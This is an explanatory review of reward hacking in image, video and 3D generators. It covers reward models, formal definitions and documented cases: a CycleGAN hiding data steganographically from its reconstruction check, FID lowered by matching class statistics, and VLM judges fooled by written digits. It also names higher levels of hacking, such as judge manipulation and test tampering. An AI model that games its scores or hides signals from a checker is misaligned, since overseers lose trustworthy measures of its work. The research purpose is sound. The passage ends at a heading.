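# Reward hacking in AI image generation: how reviewers detect it and why it is hard to audit

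## How image generators are trained on scores, and what reward hacking means

Reward hacking in image generation is a training failure. A developer tunes a generator to raise an automatic score, and the score rises while the images get worse at whatever the developer wanted the score to measure. The score is a proxy for the judgment of people, who cannot look at every picture a training run produces. Some writers call the problem reward gaming, or specification gaming when they also include robots and game-playing programs. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

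### From a prompt to a picture

To train a diffusion model, the developer gradually adds noise to captioned images, and a neural network learns to remove it. To generate a new image, the network starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt at each step. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related method, flow matching, as dominant in recent image generation. Flow matching blends each training image with noise in a known proportion and teaches the network the direction from one to the other. Autoregressive generators work more like chatbots. The one in *Janus-Pro* (2025) treats an image as a sequence of numbered codes, and a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, predicts the codes one after another.

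All of these networks first learn, roughly, to make images that would have been likely in their training collection, but likelihood is not what users want. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) notes that pushing a diffusion model harder towards likelihood often makes its images look worse. The collection is also noisy, and its captions differ from the prompts people type. Captions rarely or never mention some things users want. The paper's example is file size, which hardly any caption mentions. Prompting for a small file therefore doesn't work, but a score can reward one.

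Post-training is a second round of tuning that starts from a generator already trained to imitate images. The method came from language models, and *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) gives its stages as collecting human feedback, building a reward model from it, and optimising the generator against that model. Developers vary the order and the tools. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team first tuned its generator on hand-picked images, then ran a large round of direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse images without scoring new ones. In a small final round, the generator made new images and a reward model scored them. A developer can also use a score without further training, by generating N images and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-N).

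### From preference pairs to a reward model

A preference pair is two images for the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. To train an early reward model, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, had annotators rank between four and nine images per prompt. A ranking of nine images contains 36 pairs, and two months of work on 8,878 prompts gave 136,892 pairs. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained their reward model on about five million votes, which visitors to the public comparison site Arena had cast on images from more than 100 generators.

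The reward model takes a prompt and an image and returns one number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, give as the standard choice, turns two such numbers into a predicted vote:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose image A scores 3 and image B scores 2. The gap is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of voters would pick A. For a gap of 0, it predicts an even split, and for a gap of 2, it predicts 88%. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) gives an equivalent formula, e^(r(A)) divided by the sum of e^(r(A)) and e^(r(B)).

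Training adjusts the network to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the image the person chose. This penalty is 0.31 when the model scores the chosen image 1 point higher than the other image, and 1.31 when it scores the chosen image 1 point lower.

The formula uses only the difference between two images' scores, so adding 10 to every image's score for a prompt changes no prediction. When a score rises from 20 to 25 during tuning, the reward model therefore predicts that people will prefer the new images to the old ones, but nobody has yet checked that prediction on those images. Such predictions are often wrong even for familiar kinds of images. On 6,399 test comparisons in 2023, Xu and colleagues' model picked the same image as the annotator 65% of the time. Their annotators agreed with one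 another about as often, so the model did roughly as well as a second annotator would have, but it still disagreed with the annotator on about a third of the pairs. Tuning makes prediction harder because, as Wang and colleagues explain, strong optimisation moves the generator towards kinds of output that were rare among the reward model's training examples. For those outputs, a higher score may not mean a better image.

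### The training objective

With a reward model in hand, the usual goal of tuning is to maximise

E[r(x, c)] − β · KL(p ‖ q)

Here c is a prompt, x is an image that the generator makes for it, p is the generator under training and q is the generator it started from. The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score over many prompts and images. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the new generator's distribution of images has moved from the old one's. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the new generator more often makes images that the old one would seldom have made. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. At β = 0 training maximises the score alone, and at a very high β the generator hardly changes.

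At the exact optimum of this objective, the new generator makes each image with a probability proportional to the old probability times e^(r/β). If the old generator made two images equally often and one scores 1 point higher, the tuned generator makes the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often with β = 0.1. If the reward model gave that extra point by mistake, a small β means that images benefiting from this slight error make up almost the whole output. Real runs stop well short of the optimum, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

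Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) explained in *DPOK* that the penalty is there because a generator tuned on reward alone may overfit to the reward and lose skill that the starting model had. In a diffusion model, each denoising step on the path from noise to picture counts as one decision. The reward arrives only when the picture is finished, while the penalty adds up the drift at every step. For flow matching, Liu and colleagues showed that the drift at a step reduces to a weighted squared difference between the directions that the two networks predict.

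In practice the penalty is often small or absent. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) reports that a β of 0.001 reduced early reward hacking on several preference scores. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) leaves the penalty out of most of its experiments because it slows training. The penalty also measures only distance from the starting model, so it penalizes an improvement as much as an equally large change for the worse.

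### Three families of score

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the scores in current use into three groups, a useful division because each group misses different flaws.

Human preference and aesthetic scores predict what people like. ImageReward, PickScore and the HPS series were trained on preference pairs. The older LAION aesthetics predictor was trained on 176,000 human ratings on a scale of 1 to 10. Its score depends only on the image, so a beautiful picture of a cat scores well even when the prompt asked for a dog.

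Prompt-match scores measure whether an image contains what the prompt requested. Many use an object detector and apply a rule to its output. In Liu and colleagues' counting rule, the reward is 1 minus the size of the miscount divided by the number requested, so a picture of three cups gets a reward of 0.75 if the prompt requested four. For lettering, they count the characters that would have to change, so a sign that reads OPFN instead of OPEN also gets 0.75. These rules are exact about what they count, but the counting rule doesn't penalize ugly cups or a handle that grows out of the table.

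VLM judges are vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. The developer gives the judge a generated image and asks it for a score or for answers to questions. In 2023 Black and colleagues had such a model describe the image, then rewarded the generator based on how similar the description was to the prompt. Ban and colleagues had a language model break 10,000 prompts into 182,000 yes/no questions, and a VLM judge answered those that applied to each image. The reward was the share of yes answers.

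The families overlap. A VLM judge that works through a checklist also measures how well the image matches the prompt, and newer preference models are built on vision-language models. Ban and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B both as the base for their preference model and as their judge. They train the two for different jobs, but scores from models with the same base may well miss the same things, which would make agreement between them weaker evidence than it appears.

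### A definition, and an example

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They write J for the average amount of reward that a policy earns, a policy being any way of behaving; here, a generator. Two reward functions, say a proxy and the true goal, are hackable if there exist two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

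In words, the proxy ranks one policy higher and the true goal ranks the other higher.

For example, a bakery might want pictures for its website, generated from prompts such as "three croissants on a white plate". Generator A is the starting model, and generator B is A after tuning on a preference score. The true goal is measured by how many pictures out of 100 the baker would accept, with the right pastries in the right number and no visible fault.

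| | Average preference score (proxy) | Pictures the baker accepts (true goal) |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 2.0 | 74 |
| Generator B | 3.0 | 61 |

B scores higher on the proxy, but the baker ranks A higher, so this pair of scores is hackable, and moving from A to B is an instance of hacking. Suppose a different tuning run had produced generator C, with a score of 2.6 and 81 accepted pictures. The pair would still be hackable, because hackability in this sense is a property of the two scores. But moving from A to C would be a plain improvement, so no hacking would have occurred in that run.

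Skalse and colleagues also proved that unhackable pairs of scores are very limited when the generator may behave in any way, including random mixtures of behaviours. A proxy and the true goal are then unhackable only if they rank everything the same way or one of them is constant and so gives no information. This is because two scores that trade one virtue against another at different rates will always disagree about some pair of mixtures. If the generator is limited to a finite list of policies, useful unhackable pairs do exist.

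*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, calls this notion of an unhackable proxy too restrictive, which is a fair complaint if the aim is to separate good proxies from bad ones. Its alternative definition, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), starts with a proxy that tracks the true goal on the output of a reference policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true goal than the reference policy. For image generators, the natural reference is the base model, frozen before post-training. This definition is closer to what a reviewer can test because the base model provides a fixed baseline. In the bakery example, the result was 61, below the base model's 74.

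### Faults that are not reward hacking

A picture of a hand with six fingers is weak evidence of reward hacking, because generators make such errors even without being tuned on scores. Fan and colleagues described how generators in 2023, before any such tuning, had trouble with multiple objects, requested colours and counts. Xu and colleagues attributed distorted and duplicated limbs to noisy training images and their mismatch with users' prompts. To show reward hacking, reviewers have to compare the tuned model with the base model on the same prompts and find that the fault became more common, or some other quality fell, while the training score rose.

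A poor or lopsided training set can produce a drift that looks just like reward hacking. For their first round of tuning, the Qwen team asked for images that were clear, detailed, bright and photorealistic. If a generator tuned on such images began to answer requests for cartoons with near-photographs, those images could be the cause, even with no reward model involved. Ban and colleagues also saw a drift towards photorealism during optimisation against a preference score, so someone who sees only the finished pictures may be unable to tell which of the two caused it.

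Reward hacking does not require an intention to deceive. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean a search process that tends to move towards policies with higher proxy reward, and their definition does not require the system to have an aim or to know that anyone is checking. Wang and colleagues arrange reward hacking in levels. The lowest is the amplification of surface features that happen to score well, such as high-contrast artifacts in images. The upper levels include manipulating the judge and tampering with tests or logs, which they connect with deception in language models and agents. An image generator in an ordinary training run can only output images, so oversaturated colour is not evidence that it intends to deceive anyone.

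### Who reviews the images

Researchers who train a generator see the most because they have the score curve, the intermediate versions of the generator and samples from each. Hong and colleagues tracked eight measures through training and also looked at the pictures. Some of the measures were held-out scores, which they kept out of the training reward to check whether its gains were real.

Paid raters follow written instructions. Xu and colleagues hired theirs through an annotation company, trained them on a document of criteria, and had quality inspectors check every annotation and send bad ones back. Public voters, such as those on Arena, use their own taste to compare two images without knowing which generator made which. Ban and colleagues filtered out careless Arena voters before using the votes to train their reward model. Arena's leaderboard also measured the result, so the people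 who judged it were not wholly separate from those whose votes trained the reward model.

Automated judges are cheap enough to run on every image. Ban and colleagues used theirs to compare pictures from the tuned generator with pictures from the frozen base model, showing each pair in both orders because a judge may favour whichever image comes first. Outside auditors usually have the least evidence. They can enter prompts and study the resulting images, but unless the developer cooperates, they have no access to the score curve, the reward model or a base model for comparison.

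Researchers disagree about what causes reward hacking and which of these checks to trust. Some blame the score for missing things that people notice, and want to repair it or add other scores to cover the gaps. Others hold that any imperfect score will fail if it is optimised enough, so the developer should limit how hard and how far the generator optimises it. A more sceptical group would leave the final judgement to people who compare the images directly, not to any automatic score. Others object that human approval is one more score, which a generator can also learn to raise without making better images.

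## Documented cases in image, video and 3D generation

Researchers have described a fair number of cases in which an image system improved its score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. Some of these faults are visible in a single image, but researchers found others only by processing the image, viewing a 3D object from another side or comparing whole collections of images.

### The hidden signal in CycleGAN

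CycleGAN translates one kind of picture into another, such as aerial photographs into maps, and it learns to do so without matched pairs. It trains two networks together. Network F turns a photograph x into a map Fx, and network G turns a map y into a photograph Gy. Two further networks, the discriminators, try to tell generated pictures from real ones, which pushes F and G towards realistic output. Realism alone would allow F to return a convincing map of some other town, so training also minimises a cycle-consistency loss:

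||GFx − x|| + ||FGy − y||

The first term measures how much a photograph changes when it is converted to a map and back, and the second measures how much a map changes when it is converted to a photograph and back. A low loss here is equivalent to a high score in other cases. The designers hoped that F would have to draw the town's visible features faithfully, because G would need them to rebuild the photograph.

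Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and another, G, turned the maps back into photographs. The rebuilt photographs matched the originals suspiciously well. One original showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed that area as solid grey, yet the rebuilt photograph had the dots in the right places. G could not have placed them from the visible map alone, because a vast number of photographs with different roof colours or tree positions fit the same map. F had stored the missing details in the map as a faint pattern that varied from pixel to pixel, and G had learned to decode it. This is a form of steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. The loss was low and the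 maps looked real, but the low loss was no longer evidence that the visible map carried the photograph's content.

The researchers ran several tests to locate the information. They first stretched the contrast within each small neighbourhood of the map, which revealed fine texture in areas that had looked empty. The texture stood out in comparison with a real map treated the same way.

They then added random noise to the maps and measured how much the rebuilt photographs changed, averaging over 50 photographs. Noise with a standard deviation of just 3 out of 256 brightness levels, too faint for a person to notice, did almost as much damage as stronger noise. Smoother noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, did very little damage. G was therefore relying mostly on pixel-level detail and hardly at all on the broad shapes a person would see in the map. Saving the map as a JPEG, which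 discards fine detail, was enough to destroy the reconstruction.

In another test, they edited a tree into two different places on a grass field in the photograph and recorded how the map changed each time. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees. Each change to the map extended far beyond the tree's location. Adding one of these changes to the map of a different photograph did not reliably produce a tree.

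Chu and colleagues also adjusted the pixels of an arbitrary map until G returned a photograph they had chosen. The altered map was indistinguishable by eye from the original. The adjustment needed became smaller as training went on, so G was becoming more sensitive to faint signals. They compare the training process to an adversarial attack, in which someone makes tiny changes to an input to control a network's output. Here, ordinary training on the loss produced the attack and also made the network under attack more vulnerable to it.

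The hidden signal does harm when people rely on the visible image. In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) used CycleGAN to turn masks, which mark where cell nuclei should appear, into artificial microscope images, so that the pairs could train software to find nuclei. In a severe example, the generated image showed a single nucleus, yet the network that converts images back into masks rebuilt the full mask almost perfectly. Software trained on that pair would learn to report nuclei in empty space. The discriminator did little to prevent this, because a microscope image with some nuclei missing still looks realistic.

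Utz and colleagues removed the highest 50% of frequencies from the generated image before computing the cycle loss, which left the second network without most of the faint signal. They trained a nucleus finder on the resulting data and tested it on real images. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed nuclei and false detections, was 5.4 percentage points higher than with an unmodified CycleGAN. Even with the filter, the generator did not draw everything in the original mask, so they paired each image with its rebuilt mask, which now matched the image.

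### Lowering the Fréchet Inception Distance

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, is a score for a whole collection of generated images, which researchers use to compare generators. They pass a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception-V3, a network that learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of a collection named ImageNet. They don't use the class labels themselves, only the numbers the network computes just before it assigns a class. For each set they take the average of these numbers, μ, and a table of how they vary together, Σ. With r for real and g for generated, the distance is

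FID = ||μ_r − μ_g||² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½)

Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a table. The first part of the formula compares the averages and the second compares the spreads. A lower value is better, and two sets with identical statistics score zero.

In a simplified example of this weakness, the network gives each portrait a single number, 1 if it has a hat and 0 if it doesn't. Hats appear in 30% of the real portraits and 10% of the generated ones. The averages differ by 0.2, which contributes 0.04 when squared. The standard deviations are 0.46 and 0.30, and their squared difference adds 0.025, so the distance is 0.065. If the same generated portraits are resampled so that 30% have hats, the distance falls to zero, although no picture has improved. The hats may even be badly drawn, as long as the network detects them.

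*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) describes this experiment on a real scale, with FFHQ, a collection of face photographs. The researchers recorded the N classes that Inception-V3 ranked highest for each image. They then weighted the sampling of generated images so that these classes occurred, and occurred together, about as often as in the real photographs. FID fell sharply as N grew, although every image still came from the same generator. As a control, they computed the same distance with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and it barely changed. The classes at the top of the ranking affected FID far more than those lower down.

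The FID gain in this experiment came from selecting among finished images, not from training a generator to lower FID. This resembles best-of-N sampling, except that the score applied to the whole set of images. The result shows that FID and image quality are a hackable pair, in Skalse and colleagues' terms. A developer who picks the version of a generator with the lowest FID could unknowingly benefit from the same effect.

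*Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (2023), which proposes a rival metric to FID, gives an example of that kind of accident. It compared two generators, DDPM and StyleSwin, on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. The paper judged StyleSwin's images better, but FID ranked DDPM first. The counts of classes that Inception-V3 assigned to DDPM's images were closer to those for the real portraits. On photographs of churches, where the two generators' counts were more alike, FID ranked StyleSwin first.

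Researchers can check for the problem by recomputing FID with another network's features. *Improving Statistical Fidelity for Neural Image Compression with Implicit Local Likelihood Models* (2023) reports this check for a new image-compression method, replacing Inception-V3 with a network trained by SwAV, which uses no class labels. The method's gains on two photograph collections held up, so they didn't come only from matching ImageNet classes. The researchers could not calculate FID on a third collection because its 24 images were too few to give a useful value. FID is calculated over a set of images, so a reviewer can't tell from a single image whether the score is reliable.

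### Writing the answer into the picture

A vision-language model (VLM) used as a judge can usually read text in images, and two research teams found generators drawing lettering in place of the thing requested. In the earlier case, Black and colleagues used a reward that compared the prompt with an image description written by a VLM named LLaVA. When prompts asked for a particular number of animals, the generator learned to draw the wrong number of animals along with lettering that loosely resembled the requested number. LLaVA mistook the lettering for evidence of the count. A person counting the animals would see the error immediately.

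The same reward worked well on other prompts, so both the judge and the training method could be useful. Before tuning, the generator never succeeded with "a dolphin riding a bike". After tuning on many animals and activities together, it produced pictures that matched the prompt much more closely. Counting was hard for generators in 2023, and rough lettering was probably an easier way to get the number into LLaVA's description than drawing the right number of objects.

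In those successful runs, nearly all the images also became more like cartoons or artwork, which nobody had asked for. Black and colleagues offer two explanations. The original training collection may have shown animals doing human activities mostly in illustrations, or simple cartoons may have been easier for LLaVA to recognise. Only in the second case would the style itself be a way of raising the score. This side effect is harder to spot because a reviewer has to compare many images from before and after tuning, and can't identify it from a single cartoon of a dolphin on a bicycle.

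The second lettering case involved no further training of the generator. *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps* (Sabour, Albergo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that searches for a high-scoring image during generation. It starts from several noisy candidates and previews each with a flow map, a network that estimates the finished image directly from a half-finished one. It then scores the previews, nudges the candidates in the direction that raises the score, and periodically keeps and copies the best ones.

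To score an image, the researchers asked a VLM a yes/no question. They put its raw scores for the two answers into the Bradley-Terry formula, in place of the scores of two images, to get a reward between 0 and 1. If the score for "yes" is 5 higher than the score for "no", the reward is 0.99. The prompt was for an analog clock showing exactly 4:45, and the question was whether the clock showed that time. The search returned a clock with "4:45" written on its face instead of hands at the right time, and the VLM gave it a high reward. The researchers published the picture as an example of reward hacking, and the error is again visible at a glance.

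The first of two remedies they tried was a longer question that explicitly ruled out the cheats they had thought of. This worked for a few loopholes, but it became unreliable with four or more conditions, because it was hard to tell what the VLM was responding to and the search got stuck on mediocre images.

The other remedy was to split the question into simpler ones and add up their rewards. For the clock, the simpler questions were whether the hour hand was between 4 and 5, whether the minute hand was at 9, and whether the second hand was at 12.

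Written digits do not help an image pass any of these questions, and Sabour and colleagues found the approach more robust. It takes more compute, since the VLM has to run once per question. It also gives partial credit. A clock with the minute and second hands in place and the hour hand pointing at 2 would earn about 2 points out of 3, so a clock that shows the wrong time can still score higher than one with more of its hands misplaced. None of the questions penalises a fourth hand or numerals that are out of order. Somebody also has to know in advance which visible parts make up the goal, which is easy for a clock but much harder for a request such as "a cosy kitchen". Ban and colleagues' checklists, which break each prompt into yes/no questions during training, apply the same idea on a larger scale and are also limited by what the questions leave out.

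The search did improve images in general. On a benchmark of 600 prompts, the average share of criteria that the images met rose from 58% with the flow map alone to 76% with the search, according to a different, larger VLM. For text rendering, it rose from 4% to 48%. A few clocks with the time written on them could easily go unnoticed in such an average, especially since the evaluator was also a VLM and might accept the same lettering.

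Wang and colleagues describe another fault involving text in their 2026 survey. When rewarded for rendering requested words, some generators cover the picture with unnaturally large lettering, which makes it less realistic. They cite two papers for this, *GDRO* (2026), by Yiyang Wang and colleagues, and *Data-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (2025), by Ye and colleagues. The words are the ones the user requested, so a score that only counts wrong characters, like the lettering rule that Liu and colleagues used, does not penalize their size.

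### Blank images, frozen clips and objects with several faces

Wang and colleagues classify three further outcomes as mode collapse, in which optimisation drives a generator into a narrow set of high-scoring patterns. One is blank images, for which they cite Kim and Cho's *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (2026). As its title indicates, the reward came from the generator's own confidence rather than an outside judge. The blank images probably arose because an empty picture contains very little to be unsure about. A user would not need expertise to notice this fault.

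For blurry video frames, the survey cites *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), a paper by Yifan Wang and colleagues on tuning video generators. It attributes them to the use of a single score for the whole output, which fails to penalise faults confined to one part. Suppose a clip has 100 frames and its score is the average over frames, with 1 for a sharp frame and 0 for a blurred one. Six blurred frames lower the score only to 0.94, and slightly higher scores on the other frames could make up for that. A reviewer who pauses the clip to check it will miss the blur unless they stop on one of those six frames.

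The motionless clips come from *WorldCompass* (2026), by Zehan Wang and colleagues, which applies reinforcement learning to world models, models that generate a continuing view of an environment. The survey reports the frozen output but doesn't describe the score behind it. A reward that checks whether each frame is sharp and consistent with the previous one might produce this result, because repeating a single good frame for the whole clip would satisfy it perfectly. A user who wanted to walk down a corridor would get a still image of the corridor. Each frame would look fine on its own, so a reviewer has to compare at least two frames and know that the prompt called for movement.

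The survey's example from 3D generation is the Janus problem, named after the two-faced Roman god, in which an object has more than one front. The survey cites *Nabla-R2D3* (2025), by Qingming Liu and colleagues, which tunes 3D generators with rewards made for flat images. Such a reward scores two-dimensional views of the object, and Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the mismatch between a two-dimensional score and a three-dimensional shape.

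Suppose a preference model gives 5 to a dog seen from the front, 3 to each side view and 2 to the back. A correctly shaped dog then averages 3.25 over the four views. A dog with a face on every side could average 5, because the model scores each view separately without checking whether they are consistent. A single image of that dog may look excellent, but viewing it from all sides reveals the fault immediately. A score that compared the views could in principle detect it as well.

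Collapse can also leave each individual output looking good. Sabour and colleagues measured this in a small experiment with a known right answer, using points on a plane instead of images and a reward that should have pulled a ring of points into a zigzag. Over 500 steps, a search using the flow map's previews reached an average reward of 0.971, while one using a cruder preview reached 0.976. But the cruder search's points had bunched into small blobs that missed most of the zigzag. On a standard measure of the distance between two sets of samples, where lower is better, the cruder search scored 3.717 and the flow map search scored 0.031. Every point in a blob earns a high reward, so a reviewer would have to plot the whole set to see what was missing.

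### What it takes to see each fault

These cases can be sorted by the least evidence that would reveal them to a reviewer who does not already suspect anything.

| What the reviewer needs | Faults it reveals |
|---|---|
| One image and its prompt | Lettering in place of a count; "4:45" on the dial; oversized text; blank images |
| Several frames or views of one output | Motionless clips; blur in part of a clip; objects with several faces |
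| Many images from the same generator | Drift towards cartoons; diversity collapse |
| Real and generated collections, and a second network's features | FID lowered by matching class statistics |
| Image processing, or tests on the network that reads the image | CycleGAN's hidden signal |

The oversaturated colours and distorted objects that Wang and colleagues also list would usually belong in the first row. Utz and colleagues' microscope images belong in two rows. A reviewer who compares the picture with the mask can see that nuclei are missing, but will not see the faint signal that allowed the second network to rebuild them.

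A voter who compares two still pictures for one prompt sees only the evidence in the first row. That evidence covers most of the famous examples, perhaps because faults that anyone can see are most likely to be reported in papers. Chu and colleagues found their hidden signal because a reconstruction contained dots that the map did not. That photograph would have given them no reason to look if the roof had been plain.

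## The view that the score is at fault and can be repaired

Many researchers respond to reward hacking by repairing the score, and they can point out that the documented hacks are specific. The clock with "4:45" on its face passed because the judge accepted digits in place of hands, and Sabour and colleagues had more success when they asked about each hand separately. Utz and colleagues filtered out the frequencies in which CycleGAN could hide nuclei, and the resulting training data improved. Each time, someone looked at the pictures, worked out what the score was missing and changed it to cover the gap.

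This view can hold even if the score is imperfect, as long as its serious gaps are few and the same ones recur, so that a repair made for one generator helps with the next. If every training run exposed a new gap, developers would always be repairing the score after the fact.

### One fault under four different scores

Hong and colleagues give the best evidence that a gap can recur. They trained the autoregressive generator Janus-Pro four times from the same starting point, changing only the score. The first run used HPS, which predicts human preference. The second used Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects. The third used ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The fourth combined HPS with Grounding DINO.

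Each run mostly improved only the scores in the family it was trained on. The HPS run raised HPS and the LAION aesthetic score but lowered the Grounding DINO and ORM scores. Its scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200 of about 3,000 planned. The Grounding DINO and ORM runs each raised their own score but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA (a measure of image quality). PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, which none of the runs trained on, did not rise steadily in any run. The combined run made smaller and steadier gains, but its pictures were still oversaturated.

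The pictures fit these numbers. Hong and colleagues report that training on HPS led to vivid colours, dramatic lighting and rich backgrounds, while training on Grounding DINO or ORM led to simple, rather flat scenes centred on the requested object. The object is presumably easier to detect in such scenes.

All four runs also produced broken objects, such as tennis rackets with impossible shapes, people with duplicated limbs and, in one picture, a human body merged with a bear's head. None of these scores reliably measures whether an object is put together correctly. A detector may still recognize a tennis racket with a bent frame, for example. A single extra score for broken objects could therefore help every run, which is encouraging for the repair view.

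The paper's main gallery compares runs with and without the researchers' remedy but includes no pictures from the untuned generator. It shows that broken objects remained when the existing scores were used, but it can't show that tuning made them more common.

### Testing scores on matched pairs

Hong and colleagues then tested whether the scores detect such faults. For each prompt, they paired an image that people had labelled as free of artifacts with one labelled as having them. A score got 1 point for ranking the clean image higher, half a point for a tie and nothing for ranking the flawed image higher. Its accuracy is the average over 202 pairs. Because both images have the same prompt, a score can't get a high accuracy just because some prompts are easier than others.

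| Score | Accuracy | Pairs with the clean image higher | Pairs with the flawed image higher | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 | 161 | 39 | 2 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |

Random guessing would get about 101 pairs right, give or take 7, so HPS did no better than chance. The Aesthetic Score did worse than chance and tended to rate the flawed images higher.

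Grounding DINO and ORM had accuracies similar to that of HPS, but for a different reason. Both gave the two images the same score in more than 70% of the pairs. When the scores differed, the clean image scored higher about three times out of four. A tie neither discourages a generator from producing a flaw nor rewards it for doing so. HPS never tied, and in 94 pairs it would have rewarded the flawed image. In one pair, for a handbag to the left of a toaster, HPS gave 0.23 to the clean image and 0.29 to the flawed one. ORM gave them 0.60 and 1.0, and Grounding DINO gave both 0.9.

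ArtifactReward, in the first row, is the researchers' own repair. It shows an image to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, and asks whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. If p_yes and p_no are the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers, the reward is

R = 1 / (1 + e^(log p_yes − log p_no))

which simplifies to p_no / (p_yes + p_no). If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" a probability of 0.6, the image gets 0.75.

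The researchers tuned only the wording of the question, using about 200 labelled images, and did not retrain the model. The first version was "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" An automatic procedure found images that the model misjudged with the current wording, generated criticisms of the wording based on those errors, and rewrote it. The procedure kept the versions that best predicted the labels and repeated the process. Hong and colleagues print an example of a final version, which tells the model to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to disregard deliberate artistic styles.

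Neither the paper nor its supplement describes a split between the images used for tuning and the 202 test pairs. The pairs contain up to 404 images, so as many as half of them could have been used to choose the wording. The wording may happen to suit those images, which would make the 0.80 too high, although tuning one question can't memorise images the way retraining a network can. The paper also gives no accuracy for the first wording, so it is unclear how much the tuning helped.

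### What ArtifactReward changed in training

Hong and colleagues repeated their runs with ArtifactReward added. They also added it to T2I-R1, an existing recipe that combines HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM and a model that answers questions about the image. They tested the resulting models on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge. For example, "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce an image of mooncakes. The table shows results for the smaller, one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro with and without ArtifactReward.

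| Training score | Realism | Aesthetics | Consistency with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.242 |
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 | 0.296 → 0.300 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 | 0.291 → 0.315 |
| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 | 0.321 → 0.334 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 | 0.319 → 0.334 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.568 → 0.520 | 0.337 → 0.344 |

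Realism rose in all five cases. Aesthetics fell only in the three that included HPS, which suggests that ArtifactReward was removing some of the strong colour that HPS encourages. That is a loss only if the high aesthetic ratings were deserved.

The base model has the lowest value in every column, so by this benchmark even the runs without ArtifactReward improved the small generator in all three respects. That isn't reward hacking under the definition that compares a tuned generator with its starting point. The seven-billion-parameter version is the clearer case. Hong and colleagues found that training it on HPS alone raised aesthetics from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency from 0.434 to 0.416. With ArtifactReward added, realism reached 0.661, but consistency recovered only to 0.426, still below the base model.

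People labelled the matched pairs, but the ratings behind these gains came only from models. GPT-4o rated the images for WISE, and fine-tuned judges rated them for a second benchmark, LLM4LLM. The differences on LLM4LLM were small, and perceived quality fell slightly for the larger generator trained on HPS and Grounding DINO. The paper reports no comparison in which people chose between images made with and without ArtifactReward, so its evidence that the score is at fault is stronger than its evidence that ArtifactReward repairs it.

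### The same repair in a commercial model

The image-generation company Krea made a similar repair to a commercial product. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues, June 2026) describes a final tuning stage with four rewards, for aesthetics, prompt-following, text rendering, and artifacts and structure. The team found that optimising only for aesthetics and prompt-following could produce images that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers, malformed limbs or distorted text. These faults are obvious to people, but general-purpose VLM judges often missed them, so the team trained a separate reward model to detect them.

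Lee and colleagues don't report how often the faults occurred before and after this change. Their account is useful because it comes from a different team using a different generator, yet its list of faults is close to Hong and colleagues'. But ArtifactReward is a general VLM given a carefully worded question, so the two groups disagree somewhat about whether this job needs a specially trained model.

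In a separate part of the system, which rewrites short prompts into detailed ones, Krea also added a reward for diversity.

### Scores that mark down detail

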